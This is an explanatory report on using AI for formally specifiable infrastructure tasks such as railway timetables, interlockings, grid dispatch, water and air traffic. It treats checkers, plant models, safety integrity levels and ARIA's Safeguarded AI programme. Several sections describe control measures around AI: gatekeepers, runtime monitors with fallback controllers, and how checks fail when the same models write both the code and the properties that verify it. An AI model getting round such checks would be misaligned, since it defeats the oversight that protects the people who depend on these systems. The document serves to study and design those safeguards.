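# Using AI for formally specifiable tasks in critical infrastructure, where plausible errors are unacceptable

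## Infrastructure control, specifications and automatic checking

Critical infrastructure means the systems a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity, drinking water, railways, telephone and data networks, and air traffic control. The United States government counts sixteen such sectors, from dams and nuclear reactors to food and finance. All of them use operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as valves, breakers and trains. Failures also spread from one sector to another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example in which a broken microwave link leaves the operators of a power grid without monitoring or control. A large generating unit then goes offline, and the imbalance grows into blackouts that reach refineries, water treatment plants and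 pipelines.

Some tasks in running critical infrastructure are formally specifiable, meaning that mathematics can describe the acceptable answers precisely enough for a machine to check an answer. For example, the rule "Two trains on the same track must leave at least three minutes apart" can be written as an inequality, which a computer can test. For such tasks, an AI can propose answers and an ordinary, non-AI program can accept or reject them. This removes the need to trust the AI, but people must still trust the rest of the arrangement, including the specification and the checking program.

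### From the sensor to the planning office

In a railway tunnel under a river, for example, a sensor at the lowest point might measure the water level and send its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC). A PLC is an industrial computer that repeats one short routine for years. It reads the sensors, runs its program and sets the actuators, in this case a pump. Engineers call each repetition a scan, and the sensor, controller and actuator together a control loop. Loops cycle every few milliseconds to every few minutes, so no person reviews each decision.

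The readings also go to a control room, where a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers data from many distant sites, shows it on the operators' screens and sends their commands back to the sites. In the rail system that NIST describes, SCADA polls trains, signals and traction power, and can stop a train before it enters a flooded section. Planners, who work further from the equipment, decide weeks or months ahead which trains will run and when to overhaul the pump.

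AI can enter this chain at every point. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes its uses at each level. Most of the established uses are prediction. Some PLCs already run small pre-trained models that flag odd readings, and larger models estimate from stored data when a machine will need maintenance. Models that give advice are a step closer to the equipment, because an operator may act on it. An engineer can also ask a language model to write the pump program or choose the water level at which the pump starts. In direct control, the model's output goes to the actuator with no person in between. CISA advises operators to limit direct control by AI, and says large language models "almost certainly should not be used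 to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

The same guidance places language models mainly in business networks, well away from the equipment, but code written there can still control the equipment. For example, a pump program that a chatbot wrote in the planning office runs in the tunnel several times a second.

### A timetable, hard to find and easy to check

A repeating railway timetable shows all the basic concepts at a small scale. Planners know the problem as the Periodic Event Scheduling Problem, which Serafini and Ukovich introduced in 1989, and *Directed Temporal Tree Realization for Periodic Public Transport* (2025) gives it in one line. Suppose the pattern repeats every T minutes. Each event v (an arrival or a departure) gets a time π(v) between 0 and T − 1. Each activity linking an event v to an event w gets a window [l, u] of allowed durations. The timetable is acceptable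 if, for every activity,

(π(w) − π(v)) mod T lies in [l, u].

The "mod T" makes the clock wrap around at the end of the period. Activities cover driving between stations, waiting at a platform, passenger transfers and the minimum gap between trains (the headway).

In an hourly pattern, T = 60, and a headway of at least three minutes in both directions gives the window [3, 57]. If train A leaves at minute 58 and train B at minute 0, the formula gives (0 − 58) mod 60 = 2. This lies outside the window, so the timetable is wrong, even though the two departures look almost an hour apart on a printed sheet. Moving train B to minute 2 increases the gap to 4, which is inside the window.

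Checking a whole timetable takes one subtraction and one comparison per activity. Finding one is much harder, since even twenty events allow 60²⁰ candidate timetables, more than 10³⁵. *Optimizing Travel Time and Regenerative Energy for Periodic Timetables* (Roth, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimising passengers' travel time is NP-hard even for a network with a single station, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Some cases are still manageable, and the same paper handles a model of Berlin's Ostkreuz hub with 14 trains. This difference in difficulty makes it attractive to divide the work between search and checking. The search can use any method, including a neural network that nobody understands, because the check does not depend on how the timetable was found.

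The list of events and windows, together with the rule, forms the specification, the mathematical statement of what counts as an acceptable answer. The program that does the subtractions is the checker. The numbers depend on a plant model, which describes the physical system under control (the "plant"). The three-minute headway represents braking distances, signal spacing and the time a train needs to clear a platform. If wet leaves on the rails double the braking distance, trains three minutes apart will be too close even though the arithmetic is correct.

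A checker is sound if every output it accepts meets the specification, given the plant model. A checker that rejected every timetable would be sound but useless, so an operator has to track the rates of both unsafe acceptance, where the checker passes a dangerous output, and false rejection, where it refuses a safe one. Soundness also doesn't guarantee coverage, which is the share of the real requirements that the specification expresses and the checker tests. If nobody specified that platform 4 is too short for a twelve-car train, a sound checker can accept a timetable that sends one there.

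### Outputs, programs, networks and whole systems

The timetable is a single output, which is the easiest thing to check. The result applies only to that timetable, so the checker must run again on the next one.

A program is harder to check because it will receive inputs that nobody has listed. For the pump controller, the check must determine whether the program keeps some property, such as never running the pump against a closed valve, for every possible sequence of sensor readings. A successful proof covers all future scans until somebody edits the code.

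A trained neural network is also a fixed mathematical function, but its behaviour is determined by thousands or billions of learned numbers rather than lines of logic an engineer can read. Its specification usually ties a region of inputs to a range of permitted outputs. For example, it might require the recommended voltage to stay within five per cent of nominal for all sensor readings within two per cent of a given state. The region contains infinitely many points, so testing them one by one cannot prove that the network meets the specification.

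The whole system in operation consists of the program or network and the plant it drives. A program can pass every check on its own text and still fail in this system. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment for such failures. At each scan, the PLC program computes commands from sensor inputs and its stored memory. A simulated plant then responds to those commands for one scan interval, and its new state determines the next sensor readings, so the program's commands affect its later inputs.

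The paper's opening example is a gripper that must grasp a workpiece and lift it. A program written by a language model closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time, then starts the lift. The commands are in the right order, but the gripper sometimes needs longer than the fixed wait, even within its permitted operating range, and the lift then rises without the workpiece. The program should have waited for evidence of a grasp. A simulation can expose this error only if it models how long devices take to respond. The paper's simulation does, but it doesn't model contact forces or bending metal, so it would miss a workpiece slipping out of a closed gripper.

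### Plausible but wrong

The gripper program and the timetable with departures at 58 and 0 are both plausible but wrong outputs. Each reads like a correct answer and passes casual review, but breaks a requirement. CISA describes the same danger when it defines hallucination as fabricating "a plausible, but false, response or data", which then misinforms the operator making the decision.

Infrastructure engineers have long dealt with more obvious failures. A program that does not compile never reaches the plant. When a controller crashes, the loss of its output is detectable, and a well-designed system falls back in stages, as NIST recommends, from full automation to closer human involvement and finally to manual operation. An absurd value, such as a negative water level, fails a simple range check. A plausible but wrong output triggers none of these defences, so it can go unnoticed until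 conditions expose it, such as a cold morning when the gripper closes slowly. Human review offers less protection than it seems to, because reviewers rely on surface cues such as tidy structure, sensible names and round numbers, which language models are very good at producing.

### What a passed check establishes

Engineers have four main ways of checking, and a "pass" means something different in each. Donaldson (2026) describes them with unusual impartiality. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, spent twelve years mainly on formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving things about software) before moving to randomised testing.

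Testing runs the system on chosen or random inputs and checks the results. It works on software of almost any size and finds real faults quickly. It also needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, such as a written specification. Researchers call this the oracle problem. A pass shows only that those particular runs went well, which is why Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

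Model checking explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach. If some path leads to a violation, the tool returns that path step by step, which makes the fault much easier to fix. If the search finishes without finding one, no violation exists in the model. Large systems are hard to check because thirty on/off signals already allow more than a billion combinations, and each further signal doubles the number. Engineers therefore leave detail out of the model, but a coarser model can raise false alarms.

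In constraint solving, the engineer writes a formula that describes how the system behaves, adds the condition that the requirement fails, and uses a solver to check whether any set of values satisfies both. The solver returns any such values as a concrete counterexample. If there are none, the requirement holds within whatever the formula covers, which is often a limited number of steps or components. However, Donaldson reports that merely renaming identifiers can make a proof that used to succeed fail or time out, and that at Amazon Web Services such brittleness grew until it delayed deployments. A timeout can block a good program, but for safety that is better than admitting a bad one.

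Theorem proving has the broadest scope because its proofs can cover unlimited time and infinitely many inputs. A person or an AI writes out a complete mathematical argument, and a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle checks every step. Until recently, this took a prohibitive amount of work. For example, seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, needed about 165,000 lines of proof, and re-verifying it after adding one feature took around a person-year. AI has made theorem proving much more practical. Donaldson dates the step change to the leading models of late 2025, and points out that a hallucinated proof wastes only time, because the proof assistant rejects it. He is less sure that AI changes much for model checking, because a better language model doesn't reduce the number of states to check.

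None of these methods catches a mistake in the specification itself. A theorem prover will certify that a program meets its specification even if the specification describes the wrong behaviour. Checkers can also have bugs. Donaldson and his collaborators used random testing on commercial tools that chip designers rely on to approve hardware designs, and found cases in which the tools declared designs that behave differently to be equivalent. The vendors have since fixed these bugs.

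### The Guaranteed Safe AI scheme

Much current thinking about AI and formal checking goes back to Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper that combined three components into a general plan for AI safety. A world model describes mathematically how a given output from the AI would affect the world. A safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier checks, relative to the world model, that the AI or its output meets the specification. The AI's outputs have to pass through this system before they can affect the world.

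A control engineer will recognise the plant model, the specification and the checker. The paper's new and ambitious step is to propose for highly capable, general AI what railways and aviation already do for narrow systems. Britain's research agency ARIA now funds work along these lines. Critics object that the proofs concern a model and not the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the paper, accepts this but argues that an inexact model can still be safe to rely on. For example, a model that places a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees doesn't give its exact value, but can still be true. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for at least everything the real system might do. For the railway, that means assuming the longest braking distance any train could need. This causes more false rejections, since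 most trains stop sooner.

The guarantees also vary in strength. Some are absolute, such as a guarantee that two subsystems will never run at the same time. Others bound a probability, such as at most a one per cent chance that a temperature exceeds 15 degrees during operation. Weaker ones ensure only that an estimate will approach the right value as the computation runs longer, without guaranteeing anything about the current estimate. The probability bound is probably the most useful for an operator, because safety engineers can compare it with the failure rates they already use.

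Because any world model may be wrong, the scheme adds a simple, trusted runtime monitor that compares sensor readings with the model's predictions. When the two diverge, a fallback controller that is less capable than the AI but better understood takes over.

Automatic checking is reliable only if the program and its specification do not share the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested an adaptation of Agents4PLC, a workflow in which language models write both a PLC program and the properties used to verify it. In one task, the program had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. The program waited for confirmation of receipt before releasing the workpiece, and the generated properties required that order. In the plant, however, the receiver could confirm receipt only after the gripper had let go. The program passed its checks but never released the workpiece. Safety engineers call this a common-cause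 failure, in which two supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

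## Deciding which infrastructure tasks can be formally specified

The program that never released its workpiece passed its checks because nobody had written down how the receiver behaves. An operator choosing a task for AI therefore has to look beyond the requirements, at the equipment, the sensors and what happens after a rejection. Five questions cover most of this:

1. Can somebody state in mathematics which answers are acceptable?
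2. Is there a plant model that the responsible engineers already trust?
3. Can a program check an answer in the time available?
4. Do reliable measurements supply the inputs?
5. Is there something safe to do when the checker rejects an answer?

If the answer is no, AI may still be usable, but the operator needs a basis for trust beyond automatic checking, such as a person who makes the decision or a long record of measured performance.

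A requirement is ready to be formally specified when two competent engineers would always agree on whether a given answer is acceptable. "Keep every voltage within five per cent of nominal" meets this test, but "Reconnect the most important customers first" does not until somebody ranks the customers.

A trusted plant model is one that engineers already rely on to make decisions. It can be very large if its parts are well understood. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from the British research agency ARIA, usefully limits its scope to systems that are hard to model because "there's just a lot of moving parts", rather than because science has yet to explain the phenomenon or nobody can measure it in enough detail. It also excludes systems so sensitive to their starting conditions that predictions fail.

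The time available affects what engineers check. A planning office can spend a night on a timetable, while a control room may have five minutes for a dispatch decision. A controller that cycles every ten milliseconds has no time for a long search, so engineers prove its program correct once, before installation, and run only simple comparisons afterwards.

Even a sound checker can approve an unsafe plan if its measurements are wrong. If a level sensor sticks at 60 per cent, for example, the checker will approve a pumping schedule for a tank that is already overflowing.

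Rejecting an AI's output needs as much planning as accepting it. Infrastructure domains differ more in whether they can safely stop than in their mathematics. A railway signal can stay red, usually causing only a delay, but a power grid cannot pause while the AI tries again, because a shutdown is itself the accident to be prevented.

### Systems that can stop: railways, machines and reactors

Railways have some of the longest experience with formal specification. An interlocking is the system that controls signals and points (the movable rails that switch a train between tracks) so that trains cannot meet. *Why does it fail?* (2026) works through a fragment of the task. Engineers divide the line into units, and a route runs from one signal, over a set of units, to the next signal. A signal may show "proceed" only when it is safe to do so. In a typical interlocking, for a signal s at the start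 of a route r, that means:

proceed(s) ⇒ every unit in r is empty, all points along r lie locked in the position r needs, and no conflicting route is active.

The paper's condition is written in terms of railway concepts and doesn't refer to any particular track layout. To apply it to one station, engineers add a description of that station and a model of its actual interlocking. They write the condition, which is the difficult part, once and can reuse it at other stations, which also gives more people a chance to spot a mistake in it. The proof then depends on the accuracy of the station description. If the description omits a siding, the proof doesn't apply to the real station.

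Validating signalling data is a separate task that can be formally specified. The European Train Control System (ETCS) relies on data about the line, such as gradients, speed limits and the positions of trackside beacons. A rule might require every beacon before a curve to announce a speed no higher than the curve allows. Since the tables are finite, a program can test every entry. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) describes industrial validation of this kind by the French company CLEARSY. In 2020, France's land transport accident investigators recommended formal-proof tools for assessing such validation.

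The B in that title is the B method. With it, an engineer writes a short description in set theory and refines it step by step into code. Each step requires a proof that the more detailed version does only what the earlier one allowed. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that the method is used in automatic train protection on several busy lines and in an urban signalling system that now runs on more than 100 metro lines. EN 50128, the European standard for railway software until EN 50716 succeeded it in 2023, recommends formal methods for functions at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, which allow the fewest dangerous failures. *Software is infrastructure* also cites a cost-benefit analysis from the European project 4SECURail, which put the benefits of formal methods at 5.05 times their cost. That figure is a projection for one case, so the metro lines are better evidence.

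In a factory or pumping station, a PLC enforces similar rules. An interlock blocks a dangerous combination, such as running a machine while its access door is open. The specification must hold on every scan and often involves counting them, as in "the valve has not been open for more than N consecutive cycles". *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), the source of that example, describes an extension that translates such structured English into logic for PLCverif, CERN's model-checking tool.

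CERN had traditionally tested its PLC programs. It built the PLCverif tool to go beyond testing, because faulty control logic there can damage property or the environment and even injure people (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). CERN has used the tool since 2019 on safety-critical programs for its SPS accelerator, where it found latent safety violations that manual review had missed. PLCverif passes each program to one of several model checkers, some of which search a limited number of steps while others can prove that a property always holds.

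Interlocks are good candidates for AI-written code, since the programs are often short and a language for specifying their properties already exists. Their weak point is the sensors. If a limit switch sticks and keeps signaling that an open valve is closed, a program that has been proved correct will still act on the false signal.

Nuclear protection logic is even simpler in outline. A typical rule shuts the reactor down when at least two of four independent channels measure a pressure above the limit. The difficulty lies in component failures and timing. *A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) describes a study of fault tolerance in the protection system for the planned US EPR reactor, which has four redundant divisions in separate buildings. The researchers modelled the system as a finite state machine and wrote its requirements in temporal logic, which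 adds notions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Without delays in the model, a method that works with whole sets of reachable states performed best. When the model included delays, which made it more realistic, only bounded model checking could check the requirements. This method searches a fixed number of steps ahead, so a pass does not rule out later violations.

A reactor also has a well-rehearsed safe response, which is to shut down, although the fuel still needs cooling afterward. But a task can do well on all five questions and still leave very little for AI to do. Protection logic is short and rarely changes, and engineers already know how to produce it. AI could help draft the models and proofs before installation, but an operator would probably gain little by putting AI in the live system.

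### Systems that must keep running: power, water and air traffic

Grid dispatch means deciding how much each generator will produce. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) lists the constraints a dispatch plan must satisfy: Kirchhoff's laws of electrical circuits, thermal and voltage limits, ramp rates (how quickly a generator can change its output) and security margins. These are all equations or inequalities, and engineers already check them with power-flow solvers.

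Language models have no built-in way to enforce such limits. Rojas and colleagues warn that a schedule from one can be plausible but wrong, so somebody has to run the solver again. Engineers here rely more on numerical calculation than on formal proof, and they trust the solvers largely because they have used them for decades. If a schedule is rejected, the control room can use one from a conventional optimiser instead, but it must have that schedule ready.

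Switching changes which lines and transformers carry the power, for example to isolate a line for repair. A switching plan is a sequence of operations that must keep the grid within its limits after every step. The order also matters, because crews must never earth a live conductor or open a disconnector (a switch that cannot safely interrupt a heavy current) while the line is carrying load. Substations enforce many such rules with interlocks. Twenty switches have just over a million possible configurations, which is well within the range of model checking. Inaccurate records are a bigger worry, because a crew may have moved a switch by hand without anyone updating the control room's diagram. Rejecting a proposed plan is harmless for planned work, since the switches can stay where they are, but leaving them alone in an emergency may be dangerous.

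A water network has to keep tank levels between a minimum and a maximum, maintain enough pressure at every customer's tap, and limit how often pumps start. Hydraulic simulators such as EPANET, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency, can test a pumping schedule against these requirements in seconds on many networks. Models of water networks are less trustworthy than models of power grids, because old pipes narrow and leak at rates that nobody has measured. A simulator that works in steady steps also misses the pressure wave that follows when a valve slams shut, so an operator needs a separate limit on how quickly valves may move. Formal proof is uncommon in day-to-day water operation. If a check rejects a schedule, a tank with several hours' supply gives people time to work out what went wrong.

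Air traffic has unusually crisp requirements. Away from airports, controllers using radar typically keep aircraft five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. For a pair of predicted paths, the rule is

for every moment t in the next few minutes, d_h(t) ≥ 5 nautical miles or d_v(t) ≥ 1,000 feet,

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances. Two aircraft that pass four miles apart with 900 feet between them break the rule, and 1,100 feet would satisfy it. The check is quick, but the paths depend on wind and on what the pilots intend, so the plant model has to allow for a range of each. If the checker rejects an AI's proposed rerouting twenty minutes ahead of a conflict, the controller can solve the problem in the ordinary way.

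Collision avoidance works in the last minute or less, after separation has failed. Equipment on board tells the pilots to climb or descend. Refusing that advice isn't safe, because the aircraft are still converging, so the advice has to be proved safe before the equipment is installed. For ACAS X, a newer generation of this equipment, engineers calculate the advice in advance and store it in a large table. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities proved conditions under which an instruction keeps two aircraft apart, assuming that the pilots respond as modeled. They then compared a version of the table with those conditions and found conflicts. The 2022 survey mentions that model checking has also been used on the logic by which an autopilot switches between modes.

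### Networks, where the rules are the plant

Telecoms and cloud networks do well on the question about plant models, because much of the plant is itself made of written rules. A router forwards data according to tables that engineers can read in full. An infrastructure company might require that no packet from its office network reaches the pump controllers unless it comes from one maintenance computer, m. For every packet p:

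source(p) in Office and destination(p) in Control ⇒ source(p) = m.

Two IPv4 addresses allow 2⁶⁴ combinations, too many to test one by one, so engineers use constraint solving to look for a packet that breaks the rule. Amazon Web Services uses a similar method to check whether customers' access policies could let outsiders in.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals about cybersecurity, sketches a harder version for networks built on WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted tunnels between devices. The software to verify would hand out the keys and routes. Given the enrolled devices, their identities and an access policy, it must let only authorised devices learn about and reach the resources that the policy permits, even as devices join, change keys and lose access. The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that identities are issued correctly, so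 it would not rule out access by an attacker who had been given a valid identity.

When a checker rejects a change, it is usually safe to keep the old configuration. Revoking a stolen laptop's access is an exception, because the old configuration still lets the laptop in. Allocating 5G channels to save transmitter energy, which is on ARIA's list of candidates, is harder to specify because signal quality depends on buildings, weather and moving users. A checker can enforce power limits exactly, but any guarantee about reception can only be statistical.

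| Task | What the specification constrains | Existing formal practice | Hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid dispatch | Power balance, equipment limits, ramp rates, reserves | Numerical solvers; proof is rare | A safe response to rejection |
| Grid switching | The order of operations and the state after each one | Substation interlocks | Accurate records of switch positions |
| Rail interlocking | When a signal may show "proceed" | The B method and model checking | A correct model of the station |
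| Rail signalling data | Relations between entries in finite tables | Industrial data validation in B | Data that match the real track |
| PLC interlocks | Combinations and durations, on every scan | Model checking, as at CERN | Reliable sensors |
| Network access rules | Which packets or requests may get through | Solvers, in use at large cloud companies | Trustworthy identities |
| Aircraft separation | Minimum distances along predicted paths | Computed conflict detection; some proofs | A model of wind and intentions |
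| Collision avoidance | Safe advice for each encounter | Proofs for ACAS X | A safe response to rejection |
| Water operation | Tank levels, pressures, pump starts | Hydraulic simulation; proof is rare | A trusted model of old pipes |
| Nuclear protection | When to shut down, despite component faults | Model checking | Timing and delays |

### What resists specification

Camera perception cannot be formally specified directly, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a person. Engineers usually specify the whole system instead and work out what the camera must do. Suppose a tram travels at 10 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 10²/(2 × 1.25) = 40 metres while braking, so the camera must detect an obstacle at least 50 metres away. Engineers can prove that the tram stops in time if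 the camera does this, but they need testing to find out whether it does so in fog or low sun.

Demand forecasts pose a different problem because no correct answer exists yet when they are made. A program can check that the regional figures add up to the national one and that none is negative, but a forecast can pass both tests and be badly wrong. This matters because forecasting is an established use of machine learning on the grid. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes it alongside tools that give operators real-time recommendations. ARIA included probabilistic demand forecasting among its candidates. A statistician can test probabilistic forecasts over many days by checking whether their 90 per cent ranges contain the outcome about 90 per cent of the time, but this test gives little assurance about any particular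 day's forecast.

Emergency triage is hard to specify because people disagree about what is acceptable. After a storm, a repair crew might have to choose between reconnecting a hospital that has its own generator and a water pumping station that has none. A formula can include weights for hospitals, homes and pumps, but people have to choose the weights. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, acknowledges this problem and treats it as a subject for research. Specifications contain choices about risk and competing interests, and the people affected should be heard. The thesis still lists healthcare triage workflows as a possible application. That is reasonable if a clinician sets the priority, which is the hard part to specify, and the AI then sends the nearest suitable ambulance.

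Maintenance judgement often rests on knowledge that an experienced fitter cannot fully put into words, such as how a worn bearing sounds. The evidence is also incomplete, because when a company replaces a part early, nobody learns whether it would have lasted another six months. An AI that recommends too many replacements can therefore look accurate for years.

### Splitting a job in two

Most of these jobs contain a part that can be checked, usually close to the command that reaches the equipment. Nobody can prove that a bearing needs replacing, but a program can check that the resulting work plan never takes both pumps at a station out of service together. Similarly, a grid operator who cannot prove a demand forecast right can use a range instead of a single number, and accept a dispatch schedule only if it can meet every demand in that range.

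A water tank shows the arithmetic. Suppose a tank holds 1,200 cubic metres at midnight. It must keep 500 in reserve for firefighting, and it overflows at 3,000. An AI forecasts that customers will use 1,800 cubic metres by six in the morning and proposes to pump in 1,200. The tank would end the night with

1,200 + 1,200 − 1,800 = 600 cubic metres,

which looks fine. But suppose past demand has stayed within 15 per cent of the forecast on 99 nights out of 100, which gives a range of 1,530 to 2,070. At the top of the range the tank would end with only 330 cubic metres, so the checker rejects the schedule. The smallest acceptable volume is 1,370. (A real checker would repeat the sum for every hour, because a tank can run low at four and recover by six.)

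The result is a conditional guarantee that the reserve survives if demand stays within the range and the pumps deliver as scheduled. The forecast is still statistical, and demand will probably fall outside the range on three or four nights a year. For those nights the operator needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the forecast, such as a low-level switch that starts a standby pump. Those nights may also fall close together, because a heatwave that surprises the forecaster on Monday often lasts into Tuesday.

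Rojas and colleagues recommend a related division for language models on the grid. The model interprets the request and chooses the tools, trusted software does the calculation, and a separate check determines whether the result may reach the operator. When a task is split, people may forget that part of it is unproved. For example, "verified dispatch" accurately describes the schedule but is misleading if applied to the forecast the schedule is based on.

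### ARIA's choice of domains, and its change of course

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has had to choose its domains publicly twice. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a given application. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), suggested electricity balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G channel allocation as early demonstrations. Energy appealed partly for financial reasons, since balancing Britain's grid had cost £7 billion over 2022/3.

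The August 2024 call turned this into a list of candidates and seven criteria. The candidates included real-time power dispatch, control of railway signals, telecoms capacity, airspace efficiency and water operations. ARIA wanted problems in predictable, scientifically understood domains, with simple and complex versions so that researchers could start small. Unreliability had to be the obstacle to using AI there, biased data had to be absent or manageable, and success had to be worth billions of pounds. ARIA also asked for an existing predictor or controller to compare the AI with. An operator would also want an existing controller as a fallback. The criteria suit a funder choosing research projects, but they don't cover how long a check may take, which an operator would need to consider.

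ARIA left verified software off the list, although the call described it as highly suitable. For software, the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. ARIA excluded it because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and the agency's mission is to change people's view of what is possible.

Nine teams received funding for the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). *ARIA SAGEflex*, for example, concerns coordinating flexible electricity demand and supply at the edges of the grid. It describes reinforcement learning with many cooperating agents as a scalable way to do this, but says the lack of safety guarantees prevents grid companies from adopting it.

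The programme changed direction in November 2025 because, as its director David Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), AI models had improved faster than he had expected. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop machine-learning capabilities for the gatekeeper, but Dalrymple now expected many of those capabilities to arrive without the agency's help. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and put more into general tools for modelling and proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, because power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that once travelled on dedicated wires, and AI lets more people attack them. Software also offers quicker feedback than physical infrastructure, which mattered more to him now that he expected AI to change society sooner.

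ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications but let the existing pilots finish. Its *Safeguarded AI* web page gives a further reason. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, while developers might still have kept the riskiest models off the open market, but it now regards that hope as disproved. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

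In its cybersecurity call that month, ARIA argued that software is unusually well suited to specification. An attack on software consists of bits sent to code running on hardware, so the ways in are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". If the code is proven to do only what its specification allows, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. ARIA states that this claim excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, and that the specification may be incomplete. It therefore planned for an independent team to attack each verified system in eight-week cycles. ARIA has since funded eight projects with £22 million and still invites proposals on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

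ARIA said it changed direction because AI had advanced quickly and attacks had become more pressing. It did not say that dispatch or railway signalling had proved impossible to specify, so the pivot is weak evidence that tasks in the physical domains cannot be specified. The pivot also leaves a gap in the evidence that they can be, because the cancelled phase would have taken two to four teams from a pilot to a deployable product. Verifying a firewall in front of a substation does not establish whether the dispatch instructions passing through it are safe. Ammann expects to return to energy, transport and telecoms as the tools mature, and has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

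## Setting the error rate a service can tolerate

Once an operator has chosen a task, somebody has to decide how often a wrong answer may reach the equipment. Suppose an AI advises a grid control room and issues a dispatch every five minutes, or 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 a year. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, which is better than language models usually achieve on engineering tasks, it still gets about 105 of them wrong each year.

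The average also doesn't show when the errors happen or how much they matter. An eight-hour storm contains 96 dispatches. An AI that got all 96 wrong and every other dispatch of the year right would score 99.91 per cent. It would get the same score if its 96 errors fell on quiet nights and wasted a little fuel. A control room therefore needs a limit specifically on dangerous errors, and evidence that the limit holds in bad weather.

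### From a tolerable accident to a number

Safety engineers start from the accident they want to prevent and work back to the equipment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the basic relation:

rate of hazardous events = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand.

A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act. Suppose the water in a railway tunnel under a river rises high enough to need the emergency pump once every five years, and the operator will tolerate one flood every thousand years. The pump function may then fail on at most 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 of demands, or one in 200.

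IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The tunnel pump falls in SIL 2.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand (fewer than one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands, or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
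| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

If safety depended on the grid adviser, the hourly column would apply. Its 105 errors a year are about 0.012 an hour. If every error were dangerous, that would be 1,200 times the upper limit for SIL 1, the least demanding level. To meet the limit without a checker, the AI could make at most one dangerous error in 1.2 million decisions. At its current error rate, it would need a checker that misses fewer than one in 1,200 of its dangerous errors. CISA's advice to keep language models out of safety decisions is consistent with these numbers.

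A SIL applies to one safety function, such as "start the pump when the water reaches the mark", so it makes little sense to ask for a "SIL 3 AI". The SIL also sets how rigorous engineers must be in design, software and procedures, because the calculated failure rates leave out some kinds of failure. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, from the British safety regulator HSE, covers functions below SIL 1, which reduce a risk tenfold or less. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

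Aviation has the best-known target. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), part of the US airworthiness rules, defines as not expected to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that all the aircraft of one modern type together make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights, averaging about 90 minutes, so the failure rate must be no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

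A service's error target needs a suitable measure as well as a number. Littlewood and Strigini recommend a failure rate for a system that actively controls something dangerous, a probability of failure per demand for an emergency shutdown system, and availability for a telephone switch. For air traffic control, they warn against counting only total downtime, because a rare long outage is probably less dangerous than frequent short ones or certain kinds of wrong output.

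Engineers can derive a failure rate from a tolerable accident rate, but they have no way to calculate what accident rate is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat that choice as a social and political decision about who bears the risk and who benefits. Societies make this decision inconsistently, and seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in trains or aircraft.

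### What failure-free testing can show

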